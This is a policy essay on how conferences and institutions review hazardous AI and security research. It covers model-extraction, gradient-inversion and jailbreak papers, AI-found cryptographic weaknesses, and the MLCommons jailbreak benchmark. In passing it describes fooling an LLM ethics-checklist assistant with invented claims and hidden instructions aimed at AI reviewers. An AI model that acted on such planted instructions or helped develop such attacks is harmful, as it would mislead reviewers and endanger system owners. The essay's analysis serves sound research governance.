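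Some security researchers would reject papers whose authors have not disclosed the flaw they found. Among the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed, the chair of one research ethics committee supported this as long as the call for papers stated the requirement explicitly. A former program chair argued that authors inclined to behave unethically have no incentive to stop if conferences never reject anyone for it. A junior researcher disagreed, because publication would let many people work on a remedy, whereas rejection would leave the authors to find one alone. That objection is strongest when the system's owner has ignored a report or no owner exists. If the owner has never heard of the flaw, the authors can report it first and publish later.

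Disclosure and a tested defense can still help after an attack is public, since both may lead to a fix. But for the papers that Nishi and colleagues studied, redacting dangerous instructions from the next version does not remove them from the first, because ICLR keeps those submissions online.

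## What happened to particular hazardous papers

Following individual papers from review to publication helps in judging how dangerous they were and whether changes made anyone safer, which counts of requests and revisions cannot show. Four attack papers from NeurIPS 2020 and 2021 have enough of a public record to follow in this way. Researchers handled two other hazardous results, one in chemistry and one in cryptography, outside the conferences and in quite different ways.

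### Two requests for more discussion

In *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka studied model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it. Their theoretical paper covers a very simple kind of neural network, with a single layer of processing between input and output. They proved that an attacker can closely approximate any such network, and that the number of queries needed grows at a manageable rate as the network gets larger or the copy gets more accurate.

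Chen and colleagues agreed with this paper's ethics reviewers that the dangers were "very real" and promised to discuss them. The published version has a five-sentence paragraph on limitations and societal impact. The first two sentences describe the risk that someone could steal a company's model, then use the copy to learn sensitive facts about its training data or to find inputs that fool it. In the other three, on protection, Chen and colleagues suggest that adding noise to a model's answers might make copying provably hard, and that theory could help companies decide how many questions to allow each user.

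The authors kept their promise, though they left both ideas for later research. That seems proportionate to the hazard, because other researchers had already published practical methods for copying deeper networks, so a thief would have gained little from a proof about simple ones.

A year earlier, *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) had described a way to make AI models fail without inspecting them or sending them any questions, using only a small sample of the kind of data the models handle. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, the program chairs wanted the authors to expand their broader impact statement to cover negative effects and possible remedies. In particular, the chairs wanted them to explain whether they saw any risk in describing a new attack without also proposing a defense.

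Unlike the 2023 guidelines for ethics reviewers, the chairs' note did not call for a defense, so the authors could have complied by explaining why they thought none was necessary. Because the chairs worded the note as a request, it is unclear from the public record whether the paper was one of that year's seven conditional acceptances. In the reviews released by NeurIPS (2020), one technical reviewer had no major concerns about the paper, and the meta-reviewer asked for more examples of the attack at several strengths. The authors were therefore asked to show more of the attack and say more about its dangers in the same revision.

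### A privacy attack and its defenses

In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant sends only gradients, the adjustments to the model computed from its own data. Jeon, Kim and colleagues showed in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* that someone who sees the gradients can often reconstruct the private pictures they were computed from. The attack uses an image-generating model, which has learned what pictures usually look like, to fill in details missing from the gradients. They demonstrated the attack by recovering photographs of themselves.

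The ethics reviewer was willing to accept a discussion of protection instead of a defense, and suggested that the discussion address whether existing methods such as differential privacy might help.

In the published paper, Jeon and colleagues tested their attack on systems with some protection. When participants held back 99% of each gradient, the new attack still worked about as well as an older one did when they held back nothing. Adding a lot of random noise to the gradients weakened the attack but also slowed training. They concluded that differential privacy remains a valid defense if people apply it more conservatively, and they discussed other defenses in an appendix.

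Of the four NeurIPS papers, this one gives defenders the most practical help. It shows engineers who run federated systems that some common protections are too weak and that a stronger setting may be enough. It is less clear how much credit the ethics reviewer deserves. The authors may have run the noise tests before submitting the paper, or a technical reviewer may have asked for them. A reader would need to compare the submitted and final versions to find out.

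The authors did not invent a new defense, and they released the code for their experiments. Other researchers can use the code to test their own protections, but it also saves an attacker the work of rebuilding the method. The ethics reviewer does not mention the code in the comments that Liu and colleagues quote. For a paper like this, whether to release code may matter more than an extra paragraph on defenses.

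### A request to remove an attack

*Black-Box Dissector*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, shows how to make a better copy of an AI service that gives only its final answer. Many services also report how confident they are in each possible answer, and these are easier to copy because the confidence scores give a thief a lot of information.

An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS 2021 wanted an example attack removed from this paper. Liu and colleagues do not report which example it was, why the reviewer objected or how the authors replied. NeurIPS appears not to have published the paper, which came out the following year at the European Conference on Computer Vision. There is no evidence that the ethics review kept it out of NeurIPS, and most submissions fail on technical grounds.

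The 2022 version still includes an attack on a commercial product. The researchers copied a program that sorts pictures of waste and is sold through Amazon's online marketplace. They did not name the product. Their copy was more accurate than copies made with two earlier methods. They also tested their method against two published defenses, and it evaded both better than earlier attacks did.

If the ethics reviewer objected to the test on the commercial product, the authors did not follow the advice. If the reviewer objected to another example, they may have removed it. The new conference's reviewers may not have known about the objection.

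The missing details make it hard to judge whether the request was a good one. Removing a demonstration protects the owner of the system shown, but leaving out the product's name protects the owner almost as well. Neither protects the owners of other systems, because the paper still describes the method. Removing the demonstration could also weaken the warning to companies that sell AI models, because a general reader may find a demonstration on a real product more convincing than a test on standard research data.

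### Cases that outsiders cannot read

All four of these papers were eventually published, so they don't show how a committee treats a paper it considers too dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues mention that the chairs deliberated over the more serious cases in 2021. NeurIPS has not published those discussions, which would show what risks it considers unacceptable.

NeurIPS authors can now keep their ethics reviews private even if their paper is accepted, and those who received harsh reviews have an obvious reason to do so. Newer public cases will therefore probably make the NeurIPS process look more agreeable than it is. ICLR's public reviews are a better place to look for disputes.

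The four NeurIPS papers also predate ChatGPT, and none of them measures a dangerous capability. They would most likely harm companies that want to protect their models and people whose pictures are used to train one. An ethics reviewer who handled these papers well might still struggle with a paper about an agent that breaks into computers, because a mistake could harm far more people and there may be no defense to recommend.

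### The drug-discovery paper

The best-known case of a dangerous AI capability in chemistry began with an invitation from Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The laboratory runs a conference series on how new technology might affect security. According to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, it invited researchers, including staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to consider the security concerns raised by developments in chemistry and biology. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new medicines.

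The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules, but the researchers changed it to look for them. Within six hours, it had produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press's *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a three-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reported the exercise. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from Lentzos's university, King's College London, presents the comment as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. Ekins also took the warning to policy advisers. The US National Academies host his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*,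 which reproduce the opening of the comment.

Ethics review at a conference usually begins after the work is done, but here security specialists raised the question before the experiment. One of them, from Spiez Laboratory, became a coauthor, so the authors had expert advice on weapons while they could still decide what to do and what to publish. One of the two people the journal thanks for peer review is Carina Prunkl, who had analyzed the NeurIPS impact requirement with Ashurst and others the year before. Authors at a large conference cannot count on an ethics reviewer with that background.

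In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) disputed that the result was alarming, calling the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarking that the world already has enough of them. The objection is serious because the six-hour total counts a program's predictions, and anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules would still have to make it and find a way to spread it. A group able to do that could choose a known poison. The software would add most to the danger if it found something that existing chemical controls do not cover or that is easier to make than known weapons. The number of molecules does not show whether it did either.

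The objection also weakens the case against publication. If designing a molecule is the easy part, a short article showing that it can be done gives a would-be poisoner little help, but it can alert companies that had never considered the risk, and they can then restrict access to their software. The article would have been much harder to defend if it had included the list of molecules and a working copy of the altered program.

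NeurIPS lists this article on dual use as further reading in its Code of Ethics, even though a strict reviewer might think the code's ban on facilitating illegal activity covers software for designing chemical weapons. By recommending it, the conference seems to accept that researchers may demonstrate a dangerous capability in order to warn about it. NeurIPS has not turned that into a rule on how much detail authors may include.

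### The withheld attacks on cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in recent months while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

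The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement omits the names of the affected algorithms. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and urging everyone else to migrate quickly.

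This follows the general pattern of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, except that no single owner can repair the flaw. A fix exists, but it will protect people only as each organization replaces its cryptography. If one hostile group has the method anyway and publication would give it to 20 more, the earlier break-even formula, *N*/(*A* + *N*), implies that publication would reduce the number of attacks only if the fix already protected over 95% of targets. Organizations could not replace the internet's cryptography fast enough to reach that level in a few months.

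The argument for secrecy gets weaker as other groups make the same discovery. If 20 groups have found the method independently and publication would give it to another 20, the break-even point falls to 50%. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses and replace the cryptography quickly, but it does not require publishing a working attack before the replacement is ready.

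Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A conference cannot restrict an AI system in this way, though its program committee can ask authors to withhold a method the system discovered.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks in detail. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in production, so other cryptographers could study the attacks without putting users at risk. The two decisions fit the view that an attack's danger depends on who relies on its target. A conference could likewise ask authors whether their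 attack works on a system in use and, if so, how long a fix would take to reach its users.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets by the time the companies issued their statement. The US government had referred to the discoveries on December 2, three days before the companies explained them. The companies say they informed the government promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates of discovery. Independent cryptographers also cannot examine the attacks to judge whether the threat is as limited as the companies say.

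Peer review at a conference would have resolved some of these doubts, but it would also have shown the method to several technical reviewers and an area chair. At ICLR, the paper would have become public within weeks of submission, regardless of the reviews. Researchers with a result this dangerous therefore have good reason to avoid conferences, and their decision to do so won't appear in any record of ethics flags.

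## Other arrangements that have been tried or proposed

Ethics reviewers at a conference usually see a hazardous paper only after its authors have finished the research, and they stop following it once the conference makes its decision. Universities, security conferences and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to address these limits. Some have run for years, while others have only been proposed briefly in a paper.

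### Review before the research begins

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review makes research money conditional on an ethics review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's first year, when it covered grants from a large AI institute at the university. The researchers wanted to fill a gap left by institutional review boards, which under US rules should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces.

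Applicants attach a statement to their grant proposal that describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how their research design will reduce those risks. The organizers added the requirement to explain this because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The institute judges scientific merit first and sends a faculty panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal and send the applicants written comments. If the panel has concerns, the applicants must respond before the institute releases the money. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

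The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six teams applying for large grants and from 10 of the 35 applying for small ones, and it eventually supported every project. In a survey of the small-grant teams, 58% of respondents felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share could be well under half. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of what applicants thought beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant program because of its ethics review.

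The panel considered misuse in one of the small grants, whose applicants wanted to build models that interpret satellite images for environmental work. They recognized that authoritarian governments could use such models for surveillance, but argued that those governments already had the data to build their own. The applicants promised to work only on environmental applications, though this promise could not bind anyone who later downloaded the models. The panelists pointed out that naming a malicious use does not prevent it. They suggested further steps but did not require a reply.

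By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to a letter by Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, and the review's organizers. The panel was more demanding in a later case, when a team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the application form led the researchers to realize that someone could use the software to design poisons, much as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had shown with its own. They offered to publicize the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel then began to develop its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

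Misuse came up in 61% of the Stanford projects, while NeurIPS reviewers flagged about 0.6% of main-track papers for inappropriate applications in 2023. The two figures measure different things, because Stanford asks every applicant about risks and a conference reviewer ticks a box only if something seems wrong. But the gap suggests that people find many more possible misuses when they have to look for them. Most of those misuses are probably minor or remote, and a conference that sent 61% of its papers to ethics review would overwhelm its volunteers.

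For the invented paper on a hacking agent, a funding panel could have asked the researchers to decide in advance who would receive the code and how they would report any unknown flaws, but it could not have known how well the agent would work. The biggest limit is that funding panels don't review research that companies pay for themselves. Nobody appears to have checked whether papers from the Stanford projects handle misuse better than other papers.

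#### An ethics submission before the paper

Conferences could also reach company researchers by reviewing their research plans. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require an ethics submission before they accept a full paper. Reviewers would examine the data collection and experimental design while the authors could still change them, and leave broader criticism for the review of the full paper.

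No machine learning conference appears to have required early ethics review, and the workload would be very large. If every 2026 ICML paper had needed one early review, each of the 56 ethics reviewers would have had about 440 to read. Even the much larger NeurIPS 2025 pool would have had about 37 per reviewer. A conference could limit the requirement to topics such as hacking and biology, but authors would have to recognize that their project qualified. They may also not yet know which conference they will submit to, or may start the dangerous part of a project only after an unexpected result.

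A voluntary service would need fewer resources, but security researchers have already tried one. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that answered authors' ethics questions before they submitted a paper. It closed because few people used it, and because those who most needed advice often hadn't realized they had an ethical problem. Stanford avoids this difficulty by requiring every applicant to take part.

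### Telling the next conference about a flag

Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a rejected paper, to stop them from dropping changes they had promised. Authors would give the category of each concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern, but the earlier verdict would not be binding. Technical reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier reviews, scores or manuscript, or learn which conference had rejected the paper.

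Disclosing a paper's earlier ethics flags when it is resubmitted could make review much more consistent across conferences. New reviewers rarely raise the same flag on their own, but if authors disclosed honestly, the next conference would learn of every earlier flag.

A conference that received another conference's ethics flags would also receive the mistaken ones. If ICLR rejected flagged papers in 2026 at its average rate for 2022 to 2026, about 820 of that year's 1,100 flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn. If a third of those were then submitted to ICML, its ethics reviewers would have about 270 papers to check before ICML's own reviewers had flagged anything. That is nearly as many as they could read if each took five papers. If 35% of the flags were unfounded, as at NeurIPS in 2021, about 95 of the 270 papers would have no ethical problem.

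Researchers who write attack papers have particular reason to worry about unfounded flags, since some reviewers object to publishing attacks at all. Keeping an old flag confidential would stop it from influencing technical scores, but the ethics reviewer would still know that somebody had complained and might look harder for a fault. A fairer rule would require authors to disclose a flag unless an ethics reviewer had examined the concern and cleared the paper. This rule would work best if conferences checked more flags, including those on papers with low technical scores.

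Enforcement would also be difficult because NeurIPS and ICML keep most reviews of rejected papers private, so their chairs would have to exchange records. The 2027 call for papers for USENIX's security conference offers a precedent. It allows chairs to share confidential submissions with other conferences to catch authors who submit the same paper twice.

Security researchers have considered creating a single ethics committee for their four leading conferences. One participant in Hantke and colleagues' interviews had seen one of these conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The 20 participants rated the shared committee 4 out of 5 on average, but they had been told to ignore practical limits. Some doubted that enough people would work across several conferences' deadlines.

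For a hazardous paper, sharing review records between conferences would help most with tracking unfinished tasks. The next ethics reviewer could ask whether the authors had kept a promise to report a flaw or restrict their code.

### Ethics committees at security conferences

Security conferences routinely receive attack papers, and their ethics reviewers usually come from the field. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set up research ethics committees in 2022. Many people in the field connect this with a paper that the IEEE conference accepted in 2021. Its authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system to see whether its maintainers would notice. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* recounts that reviewers told the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The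 authors later withdrew the paper.

The committees work much like ethics review at NeurIPS, and the main difference is expertise. The first USENIX committee consisted of 15 experienced program committee members, chosen to cover different research fields. They could tell a routine attack from an unusual one, but ethics work took time away from their ordinary reviewing. CCS, another of the four leading conferences, leaves ethical questions to the chairs who oversee each research area.

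USENIX has changed its rules for authors every year since 2025. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced new ethics guidelines and an extra page to discuss ethics. The *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) was much stricter, and the 2027 call relaxed the requirement.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics | Required | Required, in an appendix with a set title | Strongly encouraged |
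| If it is missing | Rejection | Possible rejection without review | Reviewers may ask for more information |
| Code and data | Public, or explain why not | Available at submission, or explain why not | Shown to reviewers where possible, even if it will stay private |

The 2026 USENIX guidelines are the most useful model for machine learning conferences. Authors had to list everyone their research might affect, describe the harms they had and had not reduced, and explain why they went ahead with the study and why they chose to publish it. They could not justify a procedure just by citing earlier papers that had used it. USENIX also warned that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish.

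Authors who discovered a vulnerability had to report it immediately unless they had strong reasons to wait. The conference could reject a paper if its authors had neither reported the vulnerability before submission nor argued convincingly for delay. Authors also had to state whom they had told and what happened next. A reviewer can check these answers more easily than a general paragraph about misuse. The 2027 call recommends the 2026 guidelines as a source of examples but does not repeat the reporting rule.

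#### Did the rules change anything?

The 2025 requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in that year's first round, mainly because they had no ethics section. A missing section is a poor sign of danger, because many of those papers were probably harmless and a hazardous paper with the right heading would have passed this check.

More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX 2025 than for any other conference. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, and one program chair said that almost everyone hated the requirement. Half of the interviewees complained that the rules kept changing. The ACM CCS 2026 template, for example, refers authors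 to that year's USENIX policy, which USENIX has since relaxed.

No good measure yet shows whether the committees or rules prevent harm. In 2024, before the requirement, ethics-related terms appeared in 28.3% of USENIX papers and 16.5% of CCS papers, but the two conferences may simply attract different kinds of research. A better test would compare how many authors with a flaw to report had reported it before and after the 2026 rule.

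The 2026 rules would have required the invented paper's authors to report the two unknown software flaws before submitting. But the rules are no better suited to the agent's general hacking ability than the NeurIPS disclosure clause is.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why reporting flaws is harder for AI models than for ordinary software. Users expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer may prove little. A company can also change a model without telling anyone, which leaves outsiders unable to reproduce the flaw. The paper proposes that developers publish what each model is for, and that researchers report any unexpected behavior that falls outside that purpose. An independent panel would settle disputes.

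A panel of this kind could help with a jailbreak paper if the developer refused to accept a report. It might not help with the hacking agent, because breaking into a test network does not count as a flaw if the developer of the underlying language model lists security testing among its purposes.

### Automated checks

Conferences could use language models to find hazardous papers that technical reviewers miss or to help authors describe risks before they submit. NeurIPS tested the second use in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 compared authors' answers to all 15 questions on the paper checklist, including those on ethics and safeguards, with their papers. For each question, GPT-4 suggested improvements and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only the submitting authors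 saw the results.

Authors volunteered 234 submissions. Of the 78 respondents to a survey afterward, more than 70% called the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist. Of the 52 who left written comments, 20 complained that the assistant was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. Authors who submitted a paper twice usually wrote longer justifications the second time, though longer justifications are not necessarily better.

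The assistant was also easy to fool. Goldberg and colleagues used AI to rewrite authors' justifications and found that invented claims could raise the scores without any change to the research. This matters little if only the authors see the scores, since they would mislead only themselves. But if a conference used the scores to decide which papers needed ethics review, researchers could avoid scrutiny of a hazardous paper by inventing a safeguard.

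The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of very long papers and did not follow links, so it could have missed attack instructions in a late appendix or code on another website. Current models can read far more and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, so the 2024 error rate is a poor guide to what a conference could achieve now. Manipulation may still be a problem, because people who write jailbreak papers are experts at getting language models to misbehave. In 2026 USENIX reserved the right to reject papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

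No conference appears to have announced an automated system for raising ethics flags since the NeurIPS trial. USENIX plans to run open-source tools on its 2027 submissions and encourages authors to try them before submitting, but it mentions the tools in its policy on AI use, alongside rules against invented references and results.

Unlike a keyword search, a language model could recognize an attack by its meaning, but even an accurate model would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 20,000 submissions are hazardous, and the model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 1,085 papers, of which about 8% would be hazardous. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 289, of which about 31% would be hazardous. Ethics reviewers could manage the smaller number, especially if a security or biology specialist first discarded the obvious mistakes.

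The conference would also need to run the model on its own computers. If it used a commercial service, it might send an unpublished attack to the company whose product the attack targets, before the authors had decided how to report it.

### Reviewing material that stays private

Some results are useful to the public even when the full method is too dangerous to release. MLCommons, which develops standard tests for AI, faced this problem with a benchmark of how well language models resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used known types of attack to test eight models whose weights are public. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for ordinary harmful requests to 18.65% under attack.

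MLCommons published each model's overall result, the average results for each type of attack and each type of harm, and its rules for judging answers. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the list of specific attacks. It also withheld each model's results for each type of harm, partly because its automated judge made too many errors to support such detailed claims. Authorized auditors and researchers can examine the withheld records under controlled conditions, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code.

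Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues decided what to publish based on the worst realistic harm each item could cause. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible that harm could be, and whether criminals mainly lacked information or materials. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. They also consulted outside experts, who sometimes favored more openness. For example, child-safety specialists said that results for individual models would help organizations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can state their margin of error.

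Secrecy makes some of the findings harder to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust or may have failed to understand the disguised requests. Outside researchers could investigate if they had the prompts, but they now have to apply for access or trust MLCommons. Secrecy also has a scientific benefit, because developers cannot train their models to pass a test they have never seen.

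A benchmark released this way would be hard to submit to the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, which has a strict rule on releasing code. NeurIPS would have to accept danger as a convincing reason for withholding the code, and reviewers would still need a way to check the results.

The USENIX rules for 2027 let authors show dangerous code to the assigned reviewers, who must keep it confidential, and state in the paper that it will not become public. In 2026 the conference accepted papers only if anything supplied for review stayed public, which gave researchers who had built a dangerous tool a reason to show reviewers nothing. Authors can also ask the conference to hold a paper accepted in the first round for 2027 until August 11, instead of publishing it soon after mid-January. This gives a software company nearly seven more months to distribute a fix, provided the authors have not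 posted a preprint.

A machine learning conference would need several things to do the same:

- **Reviewers.** A few vetted specialists, with no stake in the system under attack, would examine the private material. The other reviewers would see a version fit for publication.
- **Secure access.** The specialists would run the code on a protected computer without downloading it. Ordinary review websites are a poor place to keep it, as ICLR's 2026 leak of reviewers' identities shows.
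- **A scoring rule.** Technical reviewers would have to accept the specialists' confirmation that the results are real, and not mark the paper down for missing code.
- **A public note.** Readers would learn what the authors withheld, why, and who had checked it.
- **A custodian.** Program chairs change every year, so a permanent organization would have to keep the material, decide who could see it later and release it once it was no longer dangerous.

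The specialists could rerun the hacking agent experiment and confirm the success rate, and the published paper would report that rate without the code. Maple and colleagues also suggest dated confidential submissions, which would let researchers prove they had made a discovery first without publishing it. ICLR would have to change the most, since it would need to keep the private material out of its public system from the day of submission.
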